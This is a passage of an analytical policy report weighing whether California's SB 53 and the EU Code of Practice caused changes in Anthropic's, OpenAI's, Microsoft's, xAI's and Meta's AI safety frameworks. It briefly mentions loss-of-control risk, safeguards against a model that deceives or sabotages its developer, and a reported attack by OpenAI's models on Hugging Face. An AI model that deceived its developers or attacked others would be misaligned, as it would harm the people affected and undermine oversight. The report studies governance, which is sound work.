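| "Similarly safe or safer" models | EU Code, whose appendix OpenAI cites |
| Changes and justifications in a changelog within 30 days | SB 53 for the deadline and justification, the EU Code for the changelog |

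California is the more likely source, because OpenAI names California and not New York. New York's final RAISE Act predates the document by two months, though, and may share some of the Californian wording.

METR's template can be used to check these attributions. METR based its version of 13 August 2025 mainly on the EU Code, then issued another on 18 November that also took account of SB 53. The November version has a section on internal-use risk reports that the August contents page lacks, which is roughly what one would expect from adding California's law to a framework written for the EU. OpenAI's passage on internal use is therefore good evidence that SB 53 influenced the text, but weak evidence that OpenAI changed its practice, because OpenAI promises the assessments only "in some cases" and may have done them before.

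The document also assigns legal responsibility for compliance to OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and to OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates. A safety team would be unlikely to write these passages without a law to comply with. In the causal graph for Larkfield, they would be public evidence of lawyers working out which duties apply.

SB 53 and the EU Code probably determined the new document's structure and legal definitions, but much of its substance came from OpenAI's existing policy. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks and says the new document applies the relevant parts of it to regulatory duties.

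### Harmful manipulation as a test between two laws

Most of the topics in these documents appear in both SB 53 and the EU Code, so they can't show which of the two influenced the companies. Harmful manipulation is an exception because it appears only in the Code. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) explains, Appendix 1.4 of the Code lists four risks that signatories must always identify: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

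SB 53 doesn't name manipulation, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers little of it. An AI that extorted money from thousands of people while acting on its own might come under the act if the losses passed $1 billion, but an AI that helped a government sway an election probably wouldn't. METR's template also suggests that the attention to manipulation didn't come from SB 53, since manipulation was already one of the template's four main risks in August 2025, before METR added SB 53.

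Anthropic's December post lists cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the tiers "across all four systemic risk categories" on 2 March 2026 and introduced "nascent risk tiers for Harmful Manipulation". "Systemic" is the EU's term, while SB 53 uses "catastrophic". If manipulation was already one of the four categories, the December version may have named the risk without giving it tiers.

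In its July summary, Anthropic says that it published the framework in December 2025 and then describes it as covering manipulation. This could easily mislead a reader into thinking that the December text had tiers for manipulation.

Anthropic said it made the March revision to match its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", not to comply with a law. It had published version 3.0 of the RSP six days earlier, which may explain why it was revising its tiers that week. But the RSP's thresholds don't cover manipulation, so the manipulation tiers can't have come from them. The EU Code is a plausible source for those tiers, because Anthropic's post accompanying version 3.0 named it among the requirements the company addresses through documents such as the compliance framework.

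The strongest evidence that the Code prompted Anthropic's manipulation tiers is that they appear in its legal document, while its voluntary one has no manipulation threshold. Suppose this pattern has a probability of 0.7 if the Code prompted the tiers and 0.1 if Anthropic's own concern did, because a company worried about manipulation would probably put it in both documents. If we start from even odds, the probability that the Code was responsible rises to 0.88. But Anthropic might have wanted to test an immature category in the compliance framework before adding it to the RSP. If that raises the second probability to 0.3, the result is only 0.70. A third possibility is that Anthropic copied Google DeepMind, which already had a manipulation category.

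OpenAI's treatment of manipulation looks even more like a response to the Code. OpenAI includes manipulation as one of the four risks and uses the phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior", which closely matches the definition in METR's Code-based template. Yet OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and provides three-tier tables for cyber offence, CBRN threats and loss of control, but not for manipulation. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three risks and is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

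OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against influence operations than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, but it also means that the Code has probably led OpenAI to include manipulation in the document without, so far, leading to much testing before release. The Code calls for measurable tiers for each systemic risk, and OpenAI may have set some in its fuller framework for the EU, which the public can't read.

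The history of the Preparedness Framework could make this case much stronger. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics say the policy "quietly dropped manipulation from its risk categories" in April 2025. This fits the publication of version 2 on 15 April, but Marchetti's article is a brief news summary, so an investigator should confirm the claim by comparing the two versions. If the claim is correct, OpenAI dropped manipulation three months before the EU published the Code, then restored it thirteen months later in a document written partly for the Code. If OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger, it would more naturally have restored manipulation to the Preparedness Framework.

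The two companies' documents don't count as independent evidence, because both companies may have drawn on the same advice about the minimum needed to satisfy the Code. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and both could have read METR's template. Anthropic calls its tiers "nascent", and OpenAI similarly cites the "nascency" of the field.

### Would they have published anyway?

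Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, long before any law required one. Even without SB 53, they would almost certainly have had public frameworks in 2026, and probably system cards too.

This reply refutes the claim that SB 53 made either company start disclosing how it manages catastrophic risk, but not the claim that frontier AI laws led them to publish these particular documents. A company acting voluntarily would more likely have updated its existing framework than written a second one that covers much of the same material, assigns duties to its subsidiaries and adopts a statute's definition of catastrophe.

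Anthropic accepted most of the sceptic's point when it argued for the law. In December, it said that responsible companies already followed these practices and that SB 53 would ensure they couldn't abandon them "quietly later". In September, it had warned that without the law, competition could push companies to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes. On this account, SB 53 is a backup cause that would keep the practices in place if companies' own reasons for following them weakened.

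If the law is a backup cause of disclosure, its effect won't show until the first cause weakens, so the 2025 and 2026 publications can't test it well. A better test would be a company that wanted to withdraw a disclosure but kept it because of the law. The early evidence on whether companies revise their documents quietly is mixed. Anthropic recorded a reason for its March 2026 revision, but the changelog explains changes to every category of tier with one phrase about threat models. The previous text is gone, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic made the tiers stricter or looser.

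### Verdicts

The table gives a separate verdict on each part of the claim. "Content" leaves out manipulation, which has its own rows.

| Company and claim | Verdict | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existence: SB 53 led it to publish a separate compliance framework | Very likely | A plan from before the bill for a second public framework, or proof that Anthropic would have published one for the EU |
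| Anthropic, timing: the January deadline determined the December date | Very likely | A publication schedule that Anthropic had fixed for December before it expected SB 53 to pass |
| Anthropic, content: SB 53 supplied most of the substance | Unlikely, though it supplied the duty to justify revisions within thirty days | A copy of version 1 with many commitments that appear in no earlier Anthropic document |
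| Anthropic, manipulation: the EU Code prompted the tiers | Probable | An Anthropic plan for the same tiers from before the Code, or evidence that it copied a competitor |
| OpenAI, existence: frontier AI laws led it to publish a separate document | Very likely for the laws together, uncertain for SB 53 alone | For the laws together, a plan for the same document that predates them. An otherwise identical draft written only for the EU would count against SB 53 |
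| OpenAI, timing: SB 53's January deadline determined the May date | Very unlikely | A record from January in which OpenAI arranged with California to publish late, in May |
| OpenAI, content: SB 53 and the EU Code supplied the legal definitions and reporting rules | Very likely | An OpenAI text from before both laws with the same wording |
| OpenAI, manipulation: the EU Code put it in the document | Likely, and very likely if the Preparedness Framework had dropped it | A current version of the Preparedness Framework that tracks manipulation, or an internal decision to restore it for other reasons |

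## Framework changes at Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their compliance documents from scratch, so the main question was whether a law had led them to do it. Revisions of an existing safety framework are harder to explain, because a company may change one clause for legal reasons, another for technical reasons and a third because nobody was following it. Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all rewrote their frameworks in the first half of 2026. Each company loosened at least one earlier promise, and each loosened promise needs its own causal claim.

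### Microsoft's yearly review

In the first version of its framework, Microsoft (2025) promised to hold "an explicit discussion" every six months about how to improve the document. In the second version, Microsoft (2026) changed this to "at least every twelve months". Microsoft says in its changelog that it made this change "to align with regulatory obligations", and describes the whole revision as an update following the completion of the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

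The claim to test is that these rules led Microsoft to review its framework less often, and that it would otherwise have kept its promise to review it every six months. The main rival explanation is that Microsoft already wanted fewer reviews and the laws gave it a respectable reason.

The claim passes the easy hoop tests. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and the EU Code requires one at least every twelve months, according to Zhu. Both rules existed before February 2026. The RAISE Act is a less likely source because Hochul didn't sign its final version until 27 March, so Microsoft would have had to work from the December statute or the agreed amendments.

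The changelog is smoking-gun evidence of where the twelve-month interval came from, because Microsoft named the laws and its new wording matches the EU Code's minimum. But neither rule required the change, since a company that reviews its framework twice a year complies with both. "Align" could mean that Microsoft's lawyers wanted one calendar for every jurisdiction, or that they saw no point in promising more than the minimum once California could enforce the promise. It could also be only a reason someone supplied to fill in the changelog.

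Two other intervals in the framework help distinguish between the explanations. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat its deeper capability assessments, which are detailed tests for dangerous abilities, at least every six months. It now repeats them only after a material change to a deployed model's risk profile, and attributes this change to "emerging industry standards", not regulation. Microsoft's explanation for the yearly review is more credible because it doesn't blame the law for every loosening. But it also loosened a more important interval without citing a legal reason, as we'd expect if it wanted to do less. One piece of evidence against that reading is that Microsoft kept the six-month interval for its first-stage tests, which screen models for early signs of dangerous abilities.

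The probabilities below are guesses, but they show how the three facts balance.

| Evidence | Probability if the laws prompted the change | Probability if Microsoft wanted fewer reviews anyway | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft cites legal duties for the twelve-month review | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| It drops the fixed interval for deeper assessments and cites industry standards | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
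| It keeps six months for first-stage tests | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The ratios multiply to 2, so starting from even odds, the laws probably prompted the change, with a probability of 0.67. The evidence is much weaker than the changelog alone suggests. A record showing that Microsoft had skipped its August 2025 discussion would favour the rival explanation, because the company would then have been changing its promise to match its practice.

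"Industry standards" may also be partly tied to the law. Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". If the industry settles on a laxer interval, a company can follow it and still argue that it meets the Code.

The same revision also strengthened several commitments, and new rules are a more plausible explanation for some of these changes. Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks that the EU Code requires signatories to identify, to the capabilities it tracks. It set no thresholds for either, and says it is still researching how to test for them and set "risk acceptance criteria", a term from the Code. It also promised to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, which matches SB 53's deadline. In the first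 version, Microsoft had promised only to publish updates at the time of adoption "where appropriate".

The law also changed which models Microsoft tests. In 2025 the company ran the first-stage tests on any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and on any model that used more than 10^26 operations in pre-training. It now tests any model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, along with models that it substantially fine-tunes. Only a company following those laws would draw the boundary this way. The new criteria probably cover more models, since the EU's threshold is lower, but they could miss a small model that turns out to be unusually capable.

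### xAI's two frameworks

xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, before California had passed SB 53. It already contained numerical thresholds. On 30 December, two days before the act took effect, xAI (2025) issued a new version under the title Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The new title uses the statute's term, the opening declares that the framework complies with SB 53, and a footnote reproduces the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The same file contains a disclosure about training data that xAI says it issued under another Californian law, AB 2013.

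SB 53 almost certainly determined the date and new title of xAI's revised framework, but it had little effect on the contents. Zhu traced 43 commitments from the August version and found that xAI had materially changed four of them and added five. This is the clearest example of relabelling among the revisions examined here, because xAI mostly presented its existing voluntary policy as a legal one.

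The December version set two limits that a model had to meet before xAI would deploy it. The model had to answer fewer than 5% of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second limit was very loose, but outsiders could check it.

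xAI (2026) replaced this version on 30 June 2026 and removed both limits. xAI now applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, with a margin of safety, and publishes no figures.

That phrase is weaker evidence of the EU Code's influence than it looks, because the December version already called its two limits "risk acceptance criteria" and xAI added only the word "systemic". The sentence around the phrase is better evidence. In it, xAI says it uses the criteria to decide whether to continue development and whether to allow "the making available on the market, and/or the use of the model". Those words also appear in Commitment 4 of the Code, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Three consecutive section headings in xAI's document, on acceptance, safety mitigations and security mitigations, repeat the titles of Commitments 4, 5 and 6 in the same order.

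In its template, METR reads the Code as requiring signatories to describe how they will comply with Commitments 2 to 6, so a company might naturally use those commitments as the outline for its framework. xAI also states in its footnotes that its terms and four risk domains follow the Code. The June version doesn't mention California's law.

The date also fits the EU explanation. xAI's framework took effect nearly a year after the duties began and 33 days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. That delay makes more sense for a company worried about fines than for one that mainly wanted to meet its duties, which would have acted in 2025. xAI's lawyers were also working on SpaceX's share offering that spring, which would have given them another reason to revise the company's public promises. The framework has two sections numbered 2.3, which is consistent with it having been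 written in a hurry.

The EU Code explains the new wording in xAI's framework but not the removal of its numerical limits. The Code calls for measurable tiers for each systemic risk, so a company that copied it faithfully would have kept its limits and added more. xAI had planned to do this, writing twice in the December version that it would add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. It changed its mind within six months, and there are at least four plausible explanations.

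| Why xAI may have removed the limits | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It moved them into a fuller text for the AI Office | A reference to confidential tiers in its dealings with the Commission |
| A new model was close to failing | A model card from early 2026 with a MASK rate near 1 in 2 |
| It stopped trusting the benchmarks | It also stops reporting MASK results |
| It feared that California or investors would hold it to a number | It goes on reporting MASK results but no longer promises to meet a limit |

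The first explanation is attractive because the June version says that xAI reviews "risk tiers" for each category but doesn't publish them. OpenAI has said that its public document summarises a fuller one, but xAI hasn't said this about its own.

The change matters to outsiders even though the old limits were lax. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "acceptable" with no measurable condition. The researchers argue that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. Readers could see when xAI removed its explicit tolerance, but without one they won't be able to tell whether the company's idea of "acceptable" changes next year.

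The June version is stronger in other places. In it, xAI adds manipulation to the risks it covers, promises to fully assess systemic risks at least once a year, and says it will proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. In December xAI had said it was "conceivable" that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Even so, Zhu counted 24 existing commitments that xAI weakened or removed in June and ten that it strengthened.

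The June version very probably took its structure and terms from the EU Code, and EU enforcement probably determined its date. The reason xAI removed two published safety limits remains unknown. SB 53 requires developers to justify material modifications, which should have helped explain the removal, but Zhu found no account of the revision from xAI. That doesn't establish a violation, since the act doesn't define "material" and xAI may have explained the revision somewhere Zhu didn't look.

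### Meta's second version

Meta called its new document the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and Zhu dates it to 7 April 2026. Meta added 57 commitments to the 49 in version 1.1, by far the most added in any revision that Zhu traced. It also strengthened 13 of the old commitments and weakened or removed 11.

Meta's changelog records the best-known change in one line, which replaces "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the measure for a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold. The full texts are closer to each other than those two phrases are. Under the old rule, Meta would not release a high-risk model externally and would work on reducing its risk to moderate. Under the new one, it may deploy such a model only with "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The prohibition became conditional, but Meta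 also set a standard of proof that the old rule lacked. Zhu coded the commitment as moving in both directions, and therefore as a weakening.

SB 53 is a poor explanation for this change. It requires companies to describe their thresholds and mitigations but doesn't specify what they must do when a model crosses a threshold, so either version of the company's rule would comply.

Meta's business strategy explains the change better. Meta had long released the weights of its main models, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so "do not release" is the only reliable rule for such a model at high risk. If the company instead runs the model on its own servers and keeps the weights, its filters and monitoring stay in place, and it makes sense to deploy with mitigations. Meta was bringing out a new line of models that spring under a new strategy, and the new rule is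 what we'd expect a company to write for hosted models. Meta also replaced "release" with "deploy" in the text of the rule, which fits this explanation.

However, the file that Meta substituted for version 1.1 in March 2025 already included "closed deployment" among the types of release to assess. The old framework therefore covered hosted models, and its instruction was still "do not release". A new strategy could have changed which type of release mattered most to Meta, but closed deployment was already part of the framework.

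Meta may also have been copying its competitors. In February 2025, Microsoft already allowed deployment of a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to medium or low. Meta's rule had been unusually strict, and the revision brought it closer to Microsoft's.

The 57 additions need a separate explanation. Meta published them 96 days after SB 53 took effect and 117 days before EU enforcement began, so they match those dates less closely than xAI's two frameworks do. If Meta was relying on version 1.1 to comply with SB 53 from January, the law doesn't explain why it waited until April to publish the additions.

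SB 53 and Meta's new models may have worked together. If these models were Meta's first to cross the act's computing threshold, its duty to publish a framework would have begun with them rather than on 1 January. The law and the model line would then be congruent explanations, not the rivals they seemed to be earlier. Training records would show when Meta first crossed the threshold.

Otherwise, the best test is to sort the additions by topic, using the full list in Zhu's published data. If many deal with internal use and critical safety incidents, the act probably prompted them. Additions on manipulation would suggest EU influence, although Meta refused to sign the Code. If most of the additions describe how Meta tests and protects hosted models, the new strategy is the better explanation.

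For now, Meta's strategy is the probable cause of the change to the high-risk rule. SB 53 is a plausible cause of the larger framework, but its date and the number of additions aren't enough to establish that it was the cause.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. In the text of the previous version that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic promised that if it was training a model that needed stronger security than it had in place, "we will pause training" until the security was ready. Anthropic had also promised to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

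Version 3.0 removed the promise to delete weights and made the pause depend on Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic will now delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

Three explanations deserve testing: the reason Anthropic gave, competition, and fear that the state would enforce the promise.

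In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that it could still achieve, while continuing to set out the risks that the whole industry would have to address together. It also said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels of capability. This is partly an admission against interest, because a developer known for caution was saying that it might not keep its best-known promise. But the audience couldn't easily check whether the old commitments had become unrealistic. An internal estimate of how long the required security would take, dated before the revision, would make this explanation much stronger.

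The stated reason already includes competition, since a unilateral pause is unrealistic only if others keep going. The new clause, which makes a delay depend on the company's lead, is close to a smoking gun for competition as a cause of the content. A company that had dropped the pause because the security was technically impossible would have no reason to add such a condition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also introduced clauses about competitors before Newsom signed SB 53, so pressure to add them existed without the act.

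The approach of more capable models explains the date better than competition does. Anthropic had faced strong competitors for years, but a promise to pause has little effect on a developer until a model is near the threshold. The two explanations are compatible, since advancing models made the promise burdensome and competition made that burden hard to accept.

Fear of enforcement explains less well why Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The company had designated another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53, so the promise was in a policy it regarded as voluntary. A company worried about enforcement would also have removed the promise before the law took effect on 1 January, but Anthropic kept it for the law's first 54 days.

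As with the invented company Larkfield, another test is whether the promise survived in a document that the law doesn't bind. Anthropic removed the unconditional pause from its voluntary policy, and Zhu, who also checked the companion documents, recorded it as weakened, not relocated. Suppose the probability that a company would drop the promise from both its legal and voluntary documents is 0.3 if it feared enforcement, since cautious lawyers might want it gone entirely, and 0.9 if it was responding to competition. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the company feared enforcement is now 0.25.

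Anthropic moved some security commitments from the RSP to its compliance framework. The framework's passage on security reviews is firmer than the auditing plans dropped from the RSP, because it describes a current practice and California can enforce it. But it leaves out the RSP's checks on a sample of controls and its tests by "industry-renowned" experts, so a breach would be harder to prove.

The pause commitment had also begun to weaken before SB 53 existed. The first RSP, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Wiener introduced SB 53 three months later. Lawyers drafting version 2.0 might have had the earlier bill,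 SB 1047, in mind, but Newsom had vetoed it two weeks before Anthropic published.

Competition, combined with the approach of more capable models, probably caused the change in version 3.0, and SB 53 is an unlikely cause. The act also didn't prevent the change, although Anthropic had said the law would stop companies from abandoning their practices. SB 53 doesn't require a commitment to halt development, and Anthropic's commitment was in a document that the act probably didn't make binding.

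### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

Larkfield's dropped promise raised the possibility that companies promise less once a state can enforce their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework under SB 53. This uncertainty adds to the incentive to promise less, because lawyers who can't tell what counts as a violation will usually prefer vaguer language.

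If this happens generally, companies should weaken more commitments after the law takes effect. By Zhu's count, weakenings instead fell from 78 per cent of the changes to existing commitments in revisions published before 1 January 2026 to 72 per cent in those published afterwards. Companies also added 121 commitments in the later revisions, compared with 52 in the earlier ones. This is only mild evidence against the hypothesis, because different companies appear in the two periods and some may have started weakening their commitments in anticipation of the law.

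A better test is to compare documents that the law probably binds with documents that it probably doesn't. Anthropic has a compliance document separate from its voluntary policy, whereas Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI seem to use one framework for everything. In their 2026 revisions, those four companies weakened, removed or relocated 50 of the 87 existing commitments that they changed (57 per cent). Anthropic did the same to 56 of 60 (93 per cent) in RSP 3.0, its voluntary policy. If enforceability weakened promises, the four companies' share should have been higher than Anthropic's.

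This comparison is limited because it sets a single Anthropic revision against four others, and Anthropic was replacing its whole system of commitments. Among the four, only DeepMind and xAI have revisions on both sides of the date. DeepMind's share of weakenings fell from 74 to 38 per cent, while xAI's rose from 59 to 71 per cent. The figures do show that the largest loosening on record took place in a document that its author considered voluntary.

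The hypothesis also predicts that companies will remove their most precise promises first, because those are the easiest to prove broken. The evidence is more favourable to this prediction. xAI removed two numerical limits from a document that it had declared compliant with SB 53, Microsoft reduced a review to the legal minimum, and Meta turned a flat prohibition into a matter of judgement. But companies were already removing precise promises before the act. A week before Newsom signed it, DeepMind removed the example of AI progress doubling in speed from one of its thresholds. Precise promises also cause trouble for engineers and executives, so they might want to delete them as much as lawyers do.

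Companies might also keep their ambitious promises in documents the law doesn't cover. OpenAI fits this prediction. It says its Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements", and it put the legal requirements in a separate document. Anthropic made a similar division but then weakened its voluntary commitments.

Microsoft is the most direct counterexample. Both versions of its framework say that if Microsoft identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until it can. Microsoft kept this sentence when it revised the framework for SB 53, although a cautious lawyer would want to remove an enforceable promise to halt development first. The promise constrains Microsoft less than it seems to, because it applies only when Microsoft itself concludes that it can't manage the risk. Still, Microsoft could have deleted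 it and covered every topic that SB 53 requires.

The law also leads companies to promise more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the EU Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". A company whose framework falls below that minimum has to add commitments, as Microsoft and xAI did when they added manipulation to the risks their frameworks cover.

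These observations fit a narrower hypothesis that companies move towards the legal minimum from both sides. Those below it add commitments, while those above it lose a reason to stay there. Microsoft moved in both directions in one document, adding two risks and halving the frequency of its reviews. On this view, legislators can avoid some of the loosening by setting the minimum no lower than what the better companies already do. California required only a yearly review, although Microsoft had promised twice-yearly reviews seven months before Newsom signed the act.

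### What one company's case says about the others

The four companies differ in their exposure to the EU Code, so an investigator can make a rough comparison. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* reports that, as of 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused. xAI reportedly signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which an investigator can check against the European Commission's (2025) list of signatories. That chapter is the relevant one here because the other two cover transparency and copyright.

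| Company | Exposure to the Code | What it revised | Sign of the Code's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Whole Code | Its only framework | Added manipulation and loss of control, without thresholds |
| Anthropic | Whole Code | Its voluntary policy | Little in the policy, because Code material goes in the compliance document |
| xAI | Safety chapter, reportedly | Its only framework | Headings, definitions and all four risks |
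| Meta | None, though the AI Act still applies | Its only framework | Depends on the topics of the 57 additions |

If the Code influences what companies write, signatories should adopt its distinctive topics. Microsoft and xAI both added one of these, manipulation, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in their compliance documents. So many companies are unlikely to have independently become concerned about manipulation within a year, especially as Microsoft and OpenAI both say they are still working out how to assess it. Microsoft added the topic six months before EU enforcement began and xAI about one month before, so the Code seems to have influenced the content of these revisions more than their timing.

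Meta did not sign the Code, so its framework can help test this conclusion. If the framework omits manipulation, the Code is the likely reason that the signatories included it. If the framework covers manipulation, the AI Act or competitors' documents may be enough to lead a company to address it. Neither result would be conclusive, because the companies chose whether to sign, and one that already planned to write about manipulation would have found signing easier.

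Signing the Code doesn't predict how well a company does on safety overall. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Mistral, a European company that had committed to the whole Code, came last. The index grades far more than frameworks, so it is weak evidence of how the Code affected the documents. But the rankings are a reason not to treat Code language in a framework as a sign that the company has become safer.

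An explanation of one company's changes applies to another company only if the same conditions hold there. Microsoft had promised more than the legal minimum in a framework that it also uses for compliance. Its case should make us only slightly more confident of similar loosening at other companies in that position, because the explanation has a probability of just 0.67. xAI's June revision is a better guide to signatories that had thin frameworks and delayed the work until fines were possible. Anthropic's case is the hardest to generalise from, because the company had made an unusually explicit promise to pause and had a separate document for legal compliance.

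The next round of laws will allow a fairer test because investigators can record their predictions in advance. Illinois compliance audits, which begin in 2028, will make broken promises easier to detect. If enforceability leads companies to weaken their promises, those with a single framework are likely to remove precise commitments during 2027, and those with two documents are likely to remove them mainly from the legal one. If competition matters more, companies are likely to loosen both kinds of document, and the timing of the changes is likely to track rivals' releases more closely than the audit date.

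## Testing and safeguards: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can compare two versions of a company's framework, but it is harder for them to find out whether SB 53 changed which tests the company runs or which safeguards it applies, because they usually see only what the company reports in its system card. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, is an unusually good case for studying this. It came out five weeks after the act took effect, and within days The Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required.

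The claim to test is that SB 53 led OpenAI to add a test or safeguard it would otherwise have left out before this release. The main rival explanation is that the model was more capable. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, and its policy had called for extra safeguards at that level since April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53.

### The disputed clause

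A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High cybersecurity capability, roughly as the ability to remove the bottlenecks that stop cyberattacks from scaling up, then describes the risk and lists the safeguards. The list includes "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages the developer's work, while others in the list protect against users who misuse the model.

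On the Midas Project's literal reading of the list, OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, and SB 53 had made following the framework a legal duty. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation on 10 February. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the table, but in the column that describes the risk.

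OpenAI had already explained this in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. The framework says that safeguards must minimise the risk associated with a capability, and if that risk arises only in combination with autonomy, a model without autonomy doesn't create it. But the drafters could have put the autonomy condition in the list of safeguards and didn't. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both found the wording unambiguous. A commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is better evidence because it came ten months before the dispute, when there was no accusation to defend. Like The Midas Project, it concluded that High cyber capability triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment,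 but it added "probably".

The strict reading might not have required much new work. Under the framework, OpenAI can show that it is protected against a misaligned model by claiming, among other things, that the model lacks autonomous capability. OpenAI could have written a report making that claim, but it had little evidence for it. It said in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. The card also said the model's cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use wouldn't be adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment.

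OpenAI handled uncertainty differently in the two cases. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. It also couldn't measure long-range autonomy well, but there it relied on substitute measures and its experts' judgement and did not apply the safeguards.

### What a binding law should have produced

The Preparedness Framework was probably OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February. If so, and if OpenAI's staff thought the clause applied, a company that took the act seriously would have put the safeguards in place or amended the framework before the release. If OpenAI did neither and was in breach, the state should eventually have acted.

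| Expected result | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards before release | Some monitoring of internal use, which OpenAI called inadequate for a formal safeguards report |
| An amended framework with a justification | A note in the system card, and no new version of the framework that spring |
| Official action over the release | None made public; a subpoena and a lawsuit concern later events |

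The missing amendment is the most informative of these results because the framework would have been so easy to amend. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 lets a company adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed. OpenAI could have added "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to the list in January and published a sentence of justification. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the company's April 2025 announcement when citing the framework. OpenAI had promised a revision in August, but none seems to have appeared by late November.

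The note in the system card may be an effect of SB 53. OpenAI published it with the model, so The Midas Project's accusation can't have prompted it. A lawyer checking the release against the act may have noticed the problem. But OpenAI had never before treated a model as High in cybersecurity, so a safety engineer applying the clause for the first time might have noticed it instead. The note is straw-in-the-wind evidence that the law influenced what OpenAI disclosed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI added a safeguard.

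The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. At the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena in an investigation of a July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) names two new laws on chatbots and toys that the office is ready to enforce, but does not mention SB 53. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) describes the grounds as public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint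 may contain other counts, so an investigator would need to read it before concluding that SB 53 played no part.

By then the February clause may no longer have been enforceable under SB 53, because in May OpenAI had designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the act. In February Nolan called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding, but in July described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. The difference could be loose wording, but it is consistent with OpenAI's change of framework.

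How strongly the missing safeguards count against SB 53's influence depends on how OpenAI's staff understood the clause that week, which may differ from how a court would read it. Assume that under a strict reading, the chance of releasing without the safeguards was 0.1 if SB 53 guided the release and 0.6 if it didn't, and that under the reading OpenAI says it intended, the chance was 0.9 either way. The table shows the probability that SB 53 guided the release, starting from even odds.

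| Chance that staff read the clause strictly | Probability that SB 53 guided the release |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 |

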